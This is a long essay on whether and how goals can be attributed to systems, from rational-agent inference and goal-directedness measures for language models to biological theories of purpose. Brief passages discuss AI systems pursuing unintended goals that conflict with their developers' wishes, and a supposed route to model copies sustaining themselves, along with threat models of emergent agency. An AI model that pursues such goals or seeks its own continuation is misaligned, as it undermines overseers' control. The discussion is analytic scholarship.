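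In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. That set always includes trivial rewards, so they needed another criterion to choose a reward from it. More data can also help. Arghal, Chen and colleagues write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) that an observer who can design new environments can in principle identify a system's goal, if the system sees everything relevant and always acts optimally. They think language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions.

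### Goals or mistakes

Inferring goals from behaviour becomes much harder without the assumption that agents act optimally. Suppose a woman loses at chess to her young son every evening. She may be trying to win but playing badly, skilfully losing on purpose, or making her moves out of habit without caring who wins.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe each such explanation as a pair. A reward function $R$ represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$ represents how she turns wants into actions, including all her biases. A pair fits if it produces the observed policy:

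$$p(R) = \pi$$

Many pairs of a reward and a planner fit any given policy. For example, a planner that picks the best action under one reward behaves identically, in every possible environment, to a planner that picks the worst action under the opposite reward. Watching a person in more situations therefore can't distinguish the two pairs.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, and Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work either. Measure the complexity $K$ of something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Running a planner on a reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. But anyone who has a program for the policy can turn it into a silly pair with a few extra lines, for example by rewarding whatever the policy does and adding a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. So,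 for some constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ that don't depend on the policy,

$$K(p,R) \ge K(\pi) - c_1 \quad \text{for every pair that fits}, \qquad K(\text{silly pair}) \le K(\pi) + c_2$$

The silly pairs are therefore almost as simple as any explanation can be. The true pair may well be longer, because it has to describe a person's tastes and her particular weaknesses separately.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the two researchers, compares the problem to choosing between general relativity and a rival theory that makes exactly the same predictions. No data can change the two theories' relative probability, and a physicist can use either for prediction. But the choice between explanations of the chess player's behaviour does matter, at least to a friend wondering whether to give her lessons.

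Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative" assumptions that can't be derived from observation alone, such as the assumption that people who groan at a result didn't want it. Dennett's assumption of rationality also makes the inference possible, but it turns every mistake into evidence of a peculiar goal.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison between stances into a calculation. They describe the same behaviour in two ways. As a *device*, the system follows a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". As an *agent*, it has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

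$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the goals under consideration, and $M_d$ is their probability averaged over all the devices.

The test world is a grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. A triangle moves up, down, left or right. Each balloon is a possible goal. A possible device chooses each move based on its *context*, meaning its last move and the contents of the cell it faces.

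Suppose the triangle, already heading right, takes ten more steps to the right along an empty corridor. The context is the same each time. Each step is the only best move for reaching the red balloon, and the wrong move for the other three, which lie behind. An agent takes the best action with probability $1-\epsilon$, and because the observer doesn't know how careless it is, $\epsilon$ could be anything from 0 to 1. Averaging over these possibilities gives

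$$\int_0^1 (1-\epsilon)^{10}\, d\epsilon = \frac{1}{11}$$

Red is one of four equally likely goals, so the agent likelihood is $1/44$. The other goals add only about a millionth.

An observer who treats the triangle as a device doesn't know at the start which move its rule assigns to this context, so the first step right has a probability of 1/4. After one step right the next has a probability of 2/5, then 3/6, and so on up to 10/13:

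$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{2}{5} \times \frac{3}{6} \times \dots \times \frac{10}{13} = \frac{6}{1716} = \frac{1}{286}$$

The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore

$$\frac{1/44}{1/44 + 1/286} = \frac{13}{15} \approx 0.87$$

Orseau and colleagues ran the full method on several longer paths. The scores below are negative log-likelihoods, so a lower score means a better prediction.

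| Movement | Score as device | Score as agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning at each wall it meets | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heading for one balloon, then switching to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
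| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (0.92) |

These results match most people's intuitions, and the third row shows that a system can count as an agent while pursuing its goal inefficiently. But the result in the fifth row depends on Orseau and colleagues allowing agents to change goals. If the goal is fixed, the agent score rises to 92.1, and the same path looks like a device's.

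The corridor example is just as sensitive. With forty possible goals instead of four, the probability of an agent falls from 0.87 to 0.39. If the observer instead gives half the weight among devices to the rule "keep going the way you were going", it falls to 0.04, although the triangle's behaviour is the same. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective, since it includes the observer's biases and background knowledge.

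They also consider a more principled list, containing every device that a computer program can describe, with shorter programs more probable. This list favours devices too much. One of the programs is an interpreter that takes a goal and calculates the best actions, so the shortest device description is longer than the agent description by at most the length of the interpreter. They suggest penalising slow programs, which makes a device less probable if it has to calculate what an agent would do.

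This approach favours treating a frozen game-playing network as an agent. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which can play strong Go without searching ahead. Describing the network as a device takes a huge list of seemingly arbitrary weights, while the description "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal. The causal test, however, generally doesn't count such a network as an agent.

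### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares a goal with pure chance, which avoids the need to list devices. In the paper's example, some cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves towards it or away. The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

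To predict a mouse that wants cheese but isn't perfect, they give each action $d$ the probability

$$\pi_\beta(d) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d']}}$$

The number $\beta$ expresses how rational the mouse is. At $\beta = 0$ it tosses a coin, and as $\beta$ grows it makes fewer and fewer mistakes. Of all policies that obtain a given amount of cheese on average, this one is the most random, or has the *maximum entropy*, so it assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its rate of success. The score is the accuracy of the best such prediction minus the accuracy of guessing among the $n$ available actions:

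$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\ln \pi_\beta(d)\big] - \ln\frac{1}{n}$$

For a mouse that heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best choice is $\beta = \ln 2$, which predicts exactly 80 per cent. The score is

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. The maximum grows with the number of decisions because a long run of successes is stronger evidence than a single success. Ten perfect choices of this kind would score 6.9.

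A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this on the grounds that they are measuring how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident, and a mouse that never gets the cheese is clearly not ignoring it. Anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance. Either way, the score doesn't measure how much the mouse wants cheese.

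When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. They tested this on a small windy grid with a goal at one corner and a cliff along the top. As they extended the goal over more squares, the score for the true reward fell because it became easier to succeed by luck, but the score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high. The optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked like strong pursuit of those squares alone, and the search found this narrower goal instead of the one the policy was optimal for.

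The score also depends on which variables the utility function may refer to. If it can refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what the policy does, as with the lectern. A thermostat stuck on "off" gets the maximum score for being off. MacDermott and colleagues remark that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would therefore not be very informative. Leaving out the variable that a system is directed at has the opposite effect and makes a goal-directed system look aimless. Means can also look like ends. If the mouse's choice affects the cheese only through the square it reaches, its score for reaching particular squares is at least as high as its score for the cheese.

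Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) give further examples of these difficulties in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. In one, a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese, so searching hard succeeds no more often than wandering at random. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The mouse's behaviour can't reveal its goal in either case, and the formula gives zero. This is reasonable if the score measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues intend, because a zero then means only that the environment provides none.

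Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or the protein in the cheese. Experiments could separate some of these goals, for example by offering cream cheese, but the list of possible goals has no end. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system and is not an objective measurement.

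### Reading beliefs and goals from internal states

The approaches so far do not use the system's internal states. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume that an observer knows these states and how they change, and ask whether the observer can consistently interpret the states as beliefs and the outputs as rational actions. Even a doorstop's internal states can be interpreted as beliefs, so goals enter through the requirement that the actions be rational.

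A *POMDP*, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the true state and gets only sensor readings that depend on it. An interpretation consists of such a problem, including its rewards, and a map $\psi$ from each internal state $m$ to probabilities for the hidden state. It has to pass two tests. When a reading arrives, the system must move to an internal state whose beliefs are exactly those that Bayes' rule prescribes. And its output $\omega(m)$ must be the best action given those beliefs:

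$$\omega(m) = \pi^*(\psi(m))$$

Their example uses a problem that the engineer Edward Sondik solved in the 1970s. The hidden state is 1 or 2, and the machine's internal state is a number from 0 to 1, which the observer interprets as the probability that the hidden state is 1. The machine outputs action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Suppose the number is 0, so that the machine is "certain" of hidden state 2. It takes action 1, after which the hidden state becomes 1 or 2 with equal probability. The sensor then shows "1" with probability 1/5 if the hidden state is 1, and 3/5 if it is 2. If the sensor does show "1", Bayes' rule gives

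$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.25$$

The machine's own update rule, which has no terms for beliefs or rewards, also takes it from 0 to 0.25. Since 0.25 is above the threshold, the machine next takes action 2, which is again optimal.

The machine never receives the rewards, and the hidden state need not exist. Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs to be consistent but not correct, so a system can be rational about a world quite unlike its own. This allows sensible descriptions of deluded agents, but it also allows trivial descriptions. For any deterministic machine, an observer can suppose that the hidden state is a copy of the machine's internal state, that the readings are random, and that the reward is for producing whatever output the machine produces. Under this interpretation, the beliefs update perfectly and every action is optimal. Biehl and Virgo therefore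 apply the word "agent" to the machine together with a particular interpretation, not to the machine alone.

### What as-if agency excludes

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that saying a system behaves as if it were an agent rules out no behaviour. They consider only outward behaviour and assume the observer knows all of it, including how the system would respond to any inputs. They represent a goal as a *teleo-environment*, which takes in the system's actions and returns sensor readings, along with a success signal that the system can't see. A system counts as rational for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher chance of achieving success at least once.

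Every system is rational for some teleo-environment (an environment with a criterion for success), because all policies are equally good in an environment where success is impossible. The same is true when the reward is constant.

A stricter demand is that the goal *specify* the behaviour, so that anyone who knows the goal and the beliefs can work out exactly what the system will do. This requires the behaviour to be the only optimal policy. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the companion paper with the proofs, McGregor and colleagues show that some teleo-environment specifies a system if and only if the system is deterministic.

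A system that behaves randomly is in effect a mixture of deterministic policies. If the mixture is optimal for some goal, so are the policies in it, so no goal makes random behaviour the only optimal policy. But for any deterministic system, one can construct a goal for which its behaviour is the only optimal policy. Under this goal, success arrives with probability one half at each step as long as the system keeps to its actual behaviour, and a single departure makes success impossible from then on. The system is then sure to succeed eventually, and any other policy risks failing. So a rock rolling downhill has a goal that specifies its path completely, while a bacterium that tumbles at random does not.

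This is nearly the opposite of what one would want from a test of agency. Limits on memory complicate the result, because a random policy can be the unique optimum among policies without memory. In a simple version of the absent-minded driver problem, a driver must take the second exit to get home but can't remember whether she has passed the first. If she always turns off, she takes the wrong exit, and if she never does, she misses both. Turning off at each exit with probability one half gets her home a quarter of the time, which is the best she can do without memory.

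The theory also shows how closely beliefs and goals depend on each other. Suppose a stranded sailor sends a distress message that gets through nine times in ten, and she receives no reply either way. If it got through, she is already safe, so her next action matters only if it didn't, and she should act as though it failed. An observer who inferred her beliefs from her actions would conclude that she was certain of failure. McGregor and colleagues prove more generally that, as a rational system gathers information, an observer can always attribute to it beliefs that follow Bayes' rule, provided those beliefs also include the assumption that it hasn't yet succeeded.

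McGregor and colleagues call their result about deterministic systems "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and think it poses a challenge for methods like that of Orseau and colleagues. It does show that optimal behaviour has no special signature. But Orseau and colleagues test only whether goals from a short list predict behaviour better than devices do, not whether a goal exists, and the rock's made-up goal would not be on a sensible list. Given the theorem, the success of their method depends entirely on which goals are listed. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework cannot rank attributions by how natural or useful they are, which was central to Dennett's idea.

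### Measuring language models

The question has some practical importance for language models, because people set them goals and would like to know how single-mindedly the models pursue those goals. A low score on the measures above is ambiguous. For example, a mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time may lack interest or have a poor sense of smell.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the share of its own ability that a model puts to use:

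$$GD = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{result of random actions}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{result of random actions}}$$

Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 centimetres high, and a model could build one of 18 centimetres by making full use of its measuring skill. If it actually builds one of 17 centimetres, its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or 2/3. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it does as well as its skill allows.

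Everitt and colleagues gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks with three to five simulated blocks, such as building the highest possible tower from two of them. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement contained a random error. They first tested the component skills separately, then simulated what a model with those skills could achieve on the whole task.

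Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

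These models date from early 2025 or before and are now far behind the best, so their scores no longer mean much. A more lasting limitation is that the method measures how fully a model pursues the goal in the prompt, while training may have given it other aims, such as keeping its answers short. A model that seems to put little effort into measuring may be trying hard to finish quickly. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity therefore also arises in laboratory tests.

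Arghal and colleagues looked inside a model to find out whether its mistakes made sense given how it represented the task. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate grids with walls to reach a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change its performance, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. But when they placed a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

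Arghal and colleagues then trained a second network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps were blurry but usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. They infer that many failures came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The figure needs some caution, because two of the four moves in an open grid often lead towards the goal, so some wrong moves would be right by chance even on an unrelated map. In mazes, where such chance matches are less common, the figure was 37.4 per cent.

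In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a different kind of failure in the same model. They decoded its beliefs about a grid with a locked door, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The *belief-action gap* is the value the model loses by not taking the best action according to those beliefs. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. Yet the decoded beliefs became less precise after reasoning, so better knowledge of the grid doesn't explain the improvement. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still walked into it.

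The weak point is the inferred values, which predicted only 45 per cent of new moves even after the model had reasoned, where guessing would get 25 per cent. A large gap may therefore mean that the model acted against its preferences, or that Okcu and colleagues inferred those preferences incorrectly. They acknowledge that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure. Their most direct evidence comes from transplanting written reasoning from one decision into another. The model's choice followed the transplanted text, whereas editing its internal activity had little effect.

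Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) studied the goals that models set for themselves, which none of the above covers. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, they let people and five models choose what to practise. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either settled on one solution and kept exploiting it or performed surprisingly badly. Copies of the same model behaved much alike.

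### Optional descriptions and real patterns

Dennett denied that goals exist only in the observer's mind, even though observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance and which goal to attribute. He imagined Martians who use physics to predict every finger movement a stockbroker makes while phoning in an order for shares. He argued that the Martians would miss something real if they didn't notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order. In *Real Patterns* (1991) he proposed that a pattern exists in some data whenever some description of the data is shorter than a complete list.

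The calculations in this section support part of that reply. Describing the triangle in the corridor as wanting the red balloon is optional, but given the four goals and the class of devices, it makes the triangle's ten steps 6.5 times as probable as describing it as a device does. The goal description has no such advantage for running in circles. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that such a number expresses the fit between a model and a system, but the fit of a given model is not a matter of opinion, because anyone who does the calculation will get the same answer.

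The reply is weaker if it only requires that a system permit an attribution, since McGregor and colleagues have shown that every system does. The attribution must also improve prediction, and how much it does so depends on the lists. Two observers with different lists can find different patterns in the same behaviour, and both patterns can be real, a consequence Dennett accepted.

A real pattern in behaviour does not always determine what the goal is. A mouse that always runs from cheese may dislike cheese and choose well, or love cheese and always choose the worst action available. The two descriptions are about equally short and predict the same runs in every maze, so an observer who wanted to help the mouse still wouldn't know whether to give it cheese.

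## Whether the purpose belongs to the system

Observers can agree on what goal a system's behaviour serves and still disagree about whose goal it is. A thermostat steers a room towards 20 degrees, but the goal is the householder's. A bacterium also steers when it swims towards sugar, though nobody set it that task. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to have a norm of its own, so anyone who applies their definition has to explain where purposes come from.

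Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, trace the contrast between organisms and artefacts to Aristotle's *Physics*. Aristotle held that animals and plants have a source of change within themselves, while a bed or a coat has none and gets its purpose from the person who made it. Most biologists today don't believe in such inner natures, so they need another way to explain how an organism could have a purpose that nobody gave it. The main candidates are negative feedback, a history of selection and self-maintenance.

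### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, developed the idea. In negative feedback, the gap between a system's present state and its goal controls what the system does next. If $e_t$ is the gap at step $t$ and the system corrects by $k$ times the gap, then

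$$e_{t+1} = e_t - k\,e_t$$

Suppose a hand carrying a glass is 10 centimetres to the left of the mouth. With $k = 0.5$, the gap shrinks to 5 centimetres and then to 2.5. With $k = 2.5$, the hand overshoots to 15 centimetres on the right, then to 22.5 on the left. Rosenblueth and colleagues pointed out that patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, make growing swings like these when they lift a glass to drink, and spill the water.

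On this theory, a torpedo that homes in on its target is purposeful in itself. A clock isn't, even though somebody designed it for a purpose, because its movement isn't directed towards a final condition. The origin of a system doesn't matter either. For Rosenblueth and colleagues, the perfect model of a cat would be another cat, whether it was born or made in a laboratory.

The philosopher Richard Taylor's *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* began the criticism in 1950. Israel Scheffler raised the best-known objection in 1959. A cat may crouch for an hour beside a mouse hole with no mouse inside. It is hunting, but no signal can reach it from a mouse that doesn't exist. Defenders usually reply that the goal is inside the system. The cat compares what it sees with an internal state that stands for a mouse, much as a thermostat compares the room's temperature with its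 set point. This answers the objection, but defenders must then explain what makes the state stand for a mouse.

Rosenblueth and Wiener, in their reply to Taylor, imagined a car chasing a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sensors were steering instead of a driver. There may well be none if the only issue is whether the car's behaviour is purposeful. But feedback explains only how behaviour can be directed at a goal, not whose goal it is, so a court would still want to know who had sent the car.

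### Purpose as history

In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) gives his two conditions for saying that the function of X is Z:

- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

On Wright's analysis, pumping blood is a function of the heart because its benefits explain why animals have hearts. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't why any animal has one. Wright meant the analysis to cover artefacts too, such as a thermostat, which is on the wall because it regulates the temperature.

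Christopher Boorse objected in 1976 that the analysis wrongly includes accidents. In one of his cases, a scientist notices a break in a hose carrying chlorine, but the escaping gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The break is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because of the break, yet nobody would say the break is *for* releasing gas.

Ruth Millikan and others dealt with such cases by requiring a history of copying. Barandiaran and Rama explain in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that, on this theory, a trait's function comes from the effects it had during natural selection. Broken hoses are excluded because they don't have descendants. The theory also allows a trait to fail at its function. A malformed heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because pumping is why earlier hearts spread. Similarly, sperm have the function of reaching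 an egg, even though most never do.

The standard difficulty for Millikan's theory comes from a story that Donald Davidson told in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, assembles an exact physical copy of a man. The copy walks, talks and digests like the original, but natural selection had no part in making it, so on the theory its heart isn't for pumping. Millikan accepted this and replied that she was describing what functions are in the actual world, where hearts have ancestors, and not what people would say about imaginary cases. That is a fair answer in biology, but it helps less with machines, since engineers can build something new that works just like the product of a long process of selection.

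### Purpose as upkeep or assignment

In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong (2025) explains that, on the organisational account, an organism's goals are its own because pursuing them helps to keep it alive. This account also gives the swamp man's heart a purpose. The blood it pumps carries oxygen to the heart itself, so within minutes it is helping to maintain the body it depends on.

A hunger striker is a harder case. Her goal is her own if any goal is, and pursuing it is killing her. Defenders of the account can reply that she is maintaining something other than her body, such as a set of commitments that lasts only as long as she acts on it. But this reply makes the account exclude less, since a superstition also lasts only as long as people act on it and so could count as maintaining itself too.

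The simplest theory of purpose in artefacts is that a thing has whatever purpose its designer or user assigns to it. This theory is very permissive, because anyone can assign a rock the purpose of bringing rain. A defender can add that the assignment must explain how the thing is built or how it behaves, which excludes the rock but still includes the torpedo.

An assigned purpose needn't be the only one a system has. Breeders shaped the sheepdog for herding and a farmer trained it, but the dog also looks for food when it is hungry. An assigned purpose also doesn't show that a system can't act. Wong observes that even if software acts only on behalf of people and depends on human agency, it can still act.

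| Source of purpose | Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Thermostat | Trained game-playing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback | Yes, it corrects its course as the concentration changes | Yes | Arguably, because it responds to each change on the board, though it may get no reading of how far it is from winning |
| Selection history | Yes, swimming fed its ancestors | Not by natural selection, though Wright's analysis allows for the designer's choice | Yes, if training counts as selection |
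| Self-maintenance | Yes | No | No |
| Assignment | No, unless somebody engineered it | Yes, by the manufacturer and the householder | Yes, by its developers |

The theories disagree most about the network. It has its present weights because they led to wins, which fits Wright's formula almost exactly. Millikan's followers could insist on copying and inheritance, but some training methods copy whole networks, vary the copies and keep the best. So a history of selection doesn't by itself distinguish organisms from machines. One remaining difference is that developers chose what training would favour, whereas nobody chose survival as the standard for bacteria.

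The theories can also disagree about a single cell. Adler's mutant *E. coli* swam towards galactose that they couldn't metabolise. They succeeded according to the feedback theory, because they reached the place they steered towards, but failed according to the selection theory, because that steering had spread by leading cells to food.

### Marks of a goal that leave origin out

The biologist Daniel McShea identifies goal-directed behaviour by two signs that an observer can check without knowing where the goal came from. *Persistence* is returning to a path towards the goal after a disturbance. *Plasticity* is finding such a path from many different starting points. A bacterium climbing a chemical gradient resumes its climb after a current knocks it off course, and it can begin from almost anywhere in the dish. A thermostat brings a room back to the set temperature after somebody opens a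 window, and it does so on both cold and mild mornings. A good game-playing network recovers from a surprising move and wins from many openings.

A marble in a bowl also has both marks. It rolls back after a push, and it reaches the bottom from any point on the rim. The defence is that the marks come in degrees and the marble has them only slightly, since a matchstick glued across the bowl would stop it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the complaint that McShea's theory is too permissive to make sense of purposes in biology. *Living systems are targeted* (2025) classes it among theories that explain the ends of living things without reference to norms. Samir Okasha has a related worry about agency in general. He told Quanta Magazine that agency often seems "no more than a fancy synonym for phenotypic or behavioral plasticity", where plasticity is the ability to respond in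 different ways.

McShea and Gunnar Babcock explain both marks by what they call *field theory*. A larger structure around the system directs it without determining every step, as a sugar gradient directs a bacterium and a gradient of gene expression directs the cells of an embryo. They conclude that all goals come from outside the system, so Aristotle was wrong to separate organisms from artefacts. Aristotle himself had trouble fitting shellfish into this division, because he believed they formed spontaneously from earth, water and warmth, with no father to pass on the inner form that was supposed to direct their growth.

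If they are right, a bacterium's goal is no more its own than a torpedo's. They can still tell the two apart in other ways, because *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) connects agency with control inside a hierarchy of structures as well as with goal-directedness. But one of Aristotle's arguments has some force against their view. Oaks and maples grow differently under the same conditions. Likewise, a gradient that attracts one species of bacterium may have no effect on another, so something about the cell has to explain which fields direct it.

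Biologists often try to avoid the issue by using the word *teleonomy* instead of *teleology*. Bourrat and Barron describe a common distinction in which teleology is actually having a goal and teleonomy is acting as if one had a goal. Teleonomy used to mean something stronger. Colin Pittendrigh, influenced by feedback theory, introduced the word in 1958 for systems that are adapted and goal-directed. He wanted to get rid of Aristotle's "final causes", which seemed to require a future result to cause earlier events. Under the new term, feedback would explain how goal-directed behaviour works, and natural selection would explain why organisms have the feedback.

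The biologist Michael Levin sees no need for the caution. He and Dennett wrote that engineers had had a science of purposeful mechanisms, free of mysticism, since the 1940s and 1950s, and suggested that biologists "catch up".

A system can also really have a goal that is not its own. A hired guard, for example, has the goal of keeping people off a building site, but it is her employer who wants them kept off.

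### Purposes from outside and machinery inside

Nicholas Shea, a philosopher at the University of London, argues that organisms and AI agents both have real purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but of fundamentally different kinds. He thinks that AI agents currently act for purposes imposed by someone else, and that only living things have purposes of their own. He makes this argument in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (Shea, 2026), a summary of a paper he published in November 2026.

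Shea denies that this is prejudice in favour of biology, because a system doesn't have to be an organism to have its own purposes. AI systems could come to have them, and he sees "tiny hints of that already". Developers could instead choose to keep making AI systems into more powerful tools. On his account, purposes of one's own arise in nature together with goal-directed behaviour, but current AI systems lack such purposes even when they start to pursue goals that conflict with what people want from them.

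That last claim is the hardest to defend. Nobody imposes an unintended goal in the way a householder sets a thermostat. Training could be said to impose it, in much the same sense that natural selection imposed hunger on animals, so Shea's view needs some further difference between training and natural selection. That difference could be self-maintenance. Hunger makes an animal eat, which keeps it alive, while a model's unintended goal usually does nothing to keep the model in existence. This could change if copies of a model had to earn the money for the computers they ran on, because their goals would then start to affect which copies lasted.

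In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini considers strong, biological-style agency emerging in software a more plausible danger than runaway growth in intelligence, partly because such agency wouldn't require high intelligence. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) suggests that a machine might have to learn by interacting with the physical world, and not just from fixed data, before anyone could establish that it had this kind of agency. The paper acknowledges that physical interaction may not be enough to give a machine an objective of its own.

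Ownership may also depend partly on how a system's goals fit together. Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that agents need ways to stop their goals from undermining one another. Someone at a buffet who wants both food and her friends' respect has to weigh the two fairly consistently, or her actions will keep undoing each other. A language-model agent that takes a new goal from every user has less need to weigh goals consistently across conversations, though it may still have to balance a user's request against its developer's rules.

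In *Critique of Agent Model* (June 2026), Xing, Deng and Hou distinguish systems by where their abilities come from. They call a system *agentic* if its competence lies in workflows that engineers have built around it, and *agentive* if its abilities arise from within. They compare systems on five dimensions: goal, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. For example, if an outer program decides when a coding assistant plans, runs tests and stops, the assistant is agentic by this definition, even if its work looks the same as that of an assistant that makes those decisions itself.

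The design that Xing and colleagues propose is meant to bring all five inside the system. The system would break its goals into subgoals, develop an identity over time, try out actions on a separately trained world model, learn to regulate itself, and direct its own learning. In a passage quoted by the writer Stephen Downes, this learning is continuous and draws on both real experience and trajectories that the system simulates. Xing and colleagues still expect such systems to stay under human oversight.

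But a goal can be inside a system without having started there. If a developer takes the instruction "never delete a file without asking" out of the prompt and trains it into the weights, the goal is now internal, but it is still the developer's. A system that breaks a goal into subgoals may likewise have been given the main goal from outside. What counts as internal also depends on where the agent ends. If the agent includes the program that runs the network, the workflow is already internal.

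A system could therefore be agentive in Xing and colleagues' sense without having purposes of its own in Shea's sense. Conversely, a bacterium has its own purposes in Shea's sense but isn't agentive in Xing and colleagues' sense, because it has no separately trained world model and no evolving identity.

### Identical systems with different pasts

Suppose two game-playing networks have the same weights, but one got them from millions of training games and the other got them by coincidence from a random-number generator. The two networks choose the same move in every position. If purposes come from a history of selection, only the trained network plays *in order to* win. Butlin's requirement that an agent's behaviour come from the right kind of learning has the same result.

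This is awkward for a formal definition. Let $A(d)$ be its verdict on a system with the mathematical description $d$. If the description covers only the system's present state and the rules by which it changes, the two networks have the same description, so

$$d_1 = d_2 \quad \Rightarrow \quad A(d_1) = A(d_2)$$

No rule of this kind can take a system's origin into account. Adding the system's past to the description wouldn't improve any prediction for somebody who already knew its complete present state and the rules governing how it changes. A definition that included the past would also classify some systems differently even though no test of the systems themselves could tell them apart.

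Those who think agency depends on a system's history can reply that people rarely know the system's complete state. Knowing that training produced a network is a good reason to expect it to play well in positions nobody has tried, while a record of wins by a network with random weights would look like luck. This is true, but it shows only that history is evidence of agency, as a diploma is evidence of skill, and not that history is part of what agency is.

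They have a better argument, which is based on failure. When both networks lose to an unusual opening, it seems natural to say that the trained one made a mistake, while the random one merely produced some moves. If an agent must be able to fail by some standard, that standard has to come from something other than the moves alone. Selection history supplies one. Self-maintenance also supplies one, and doesn't require ancestors, but it applies only to systems that maintain themselves, which neither network does.

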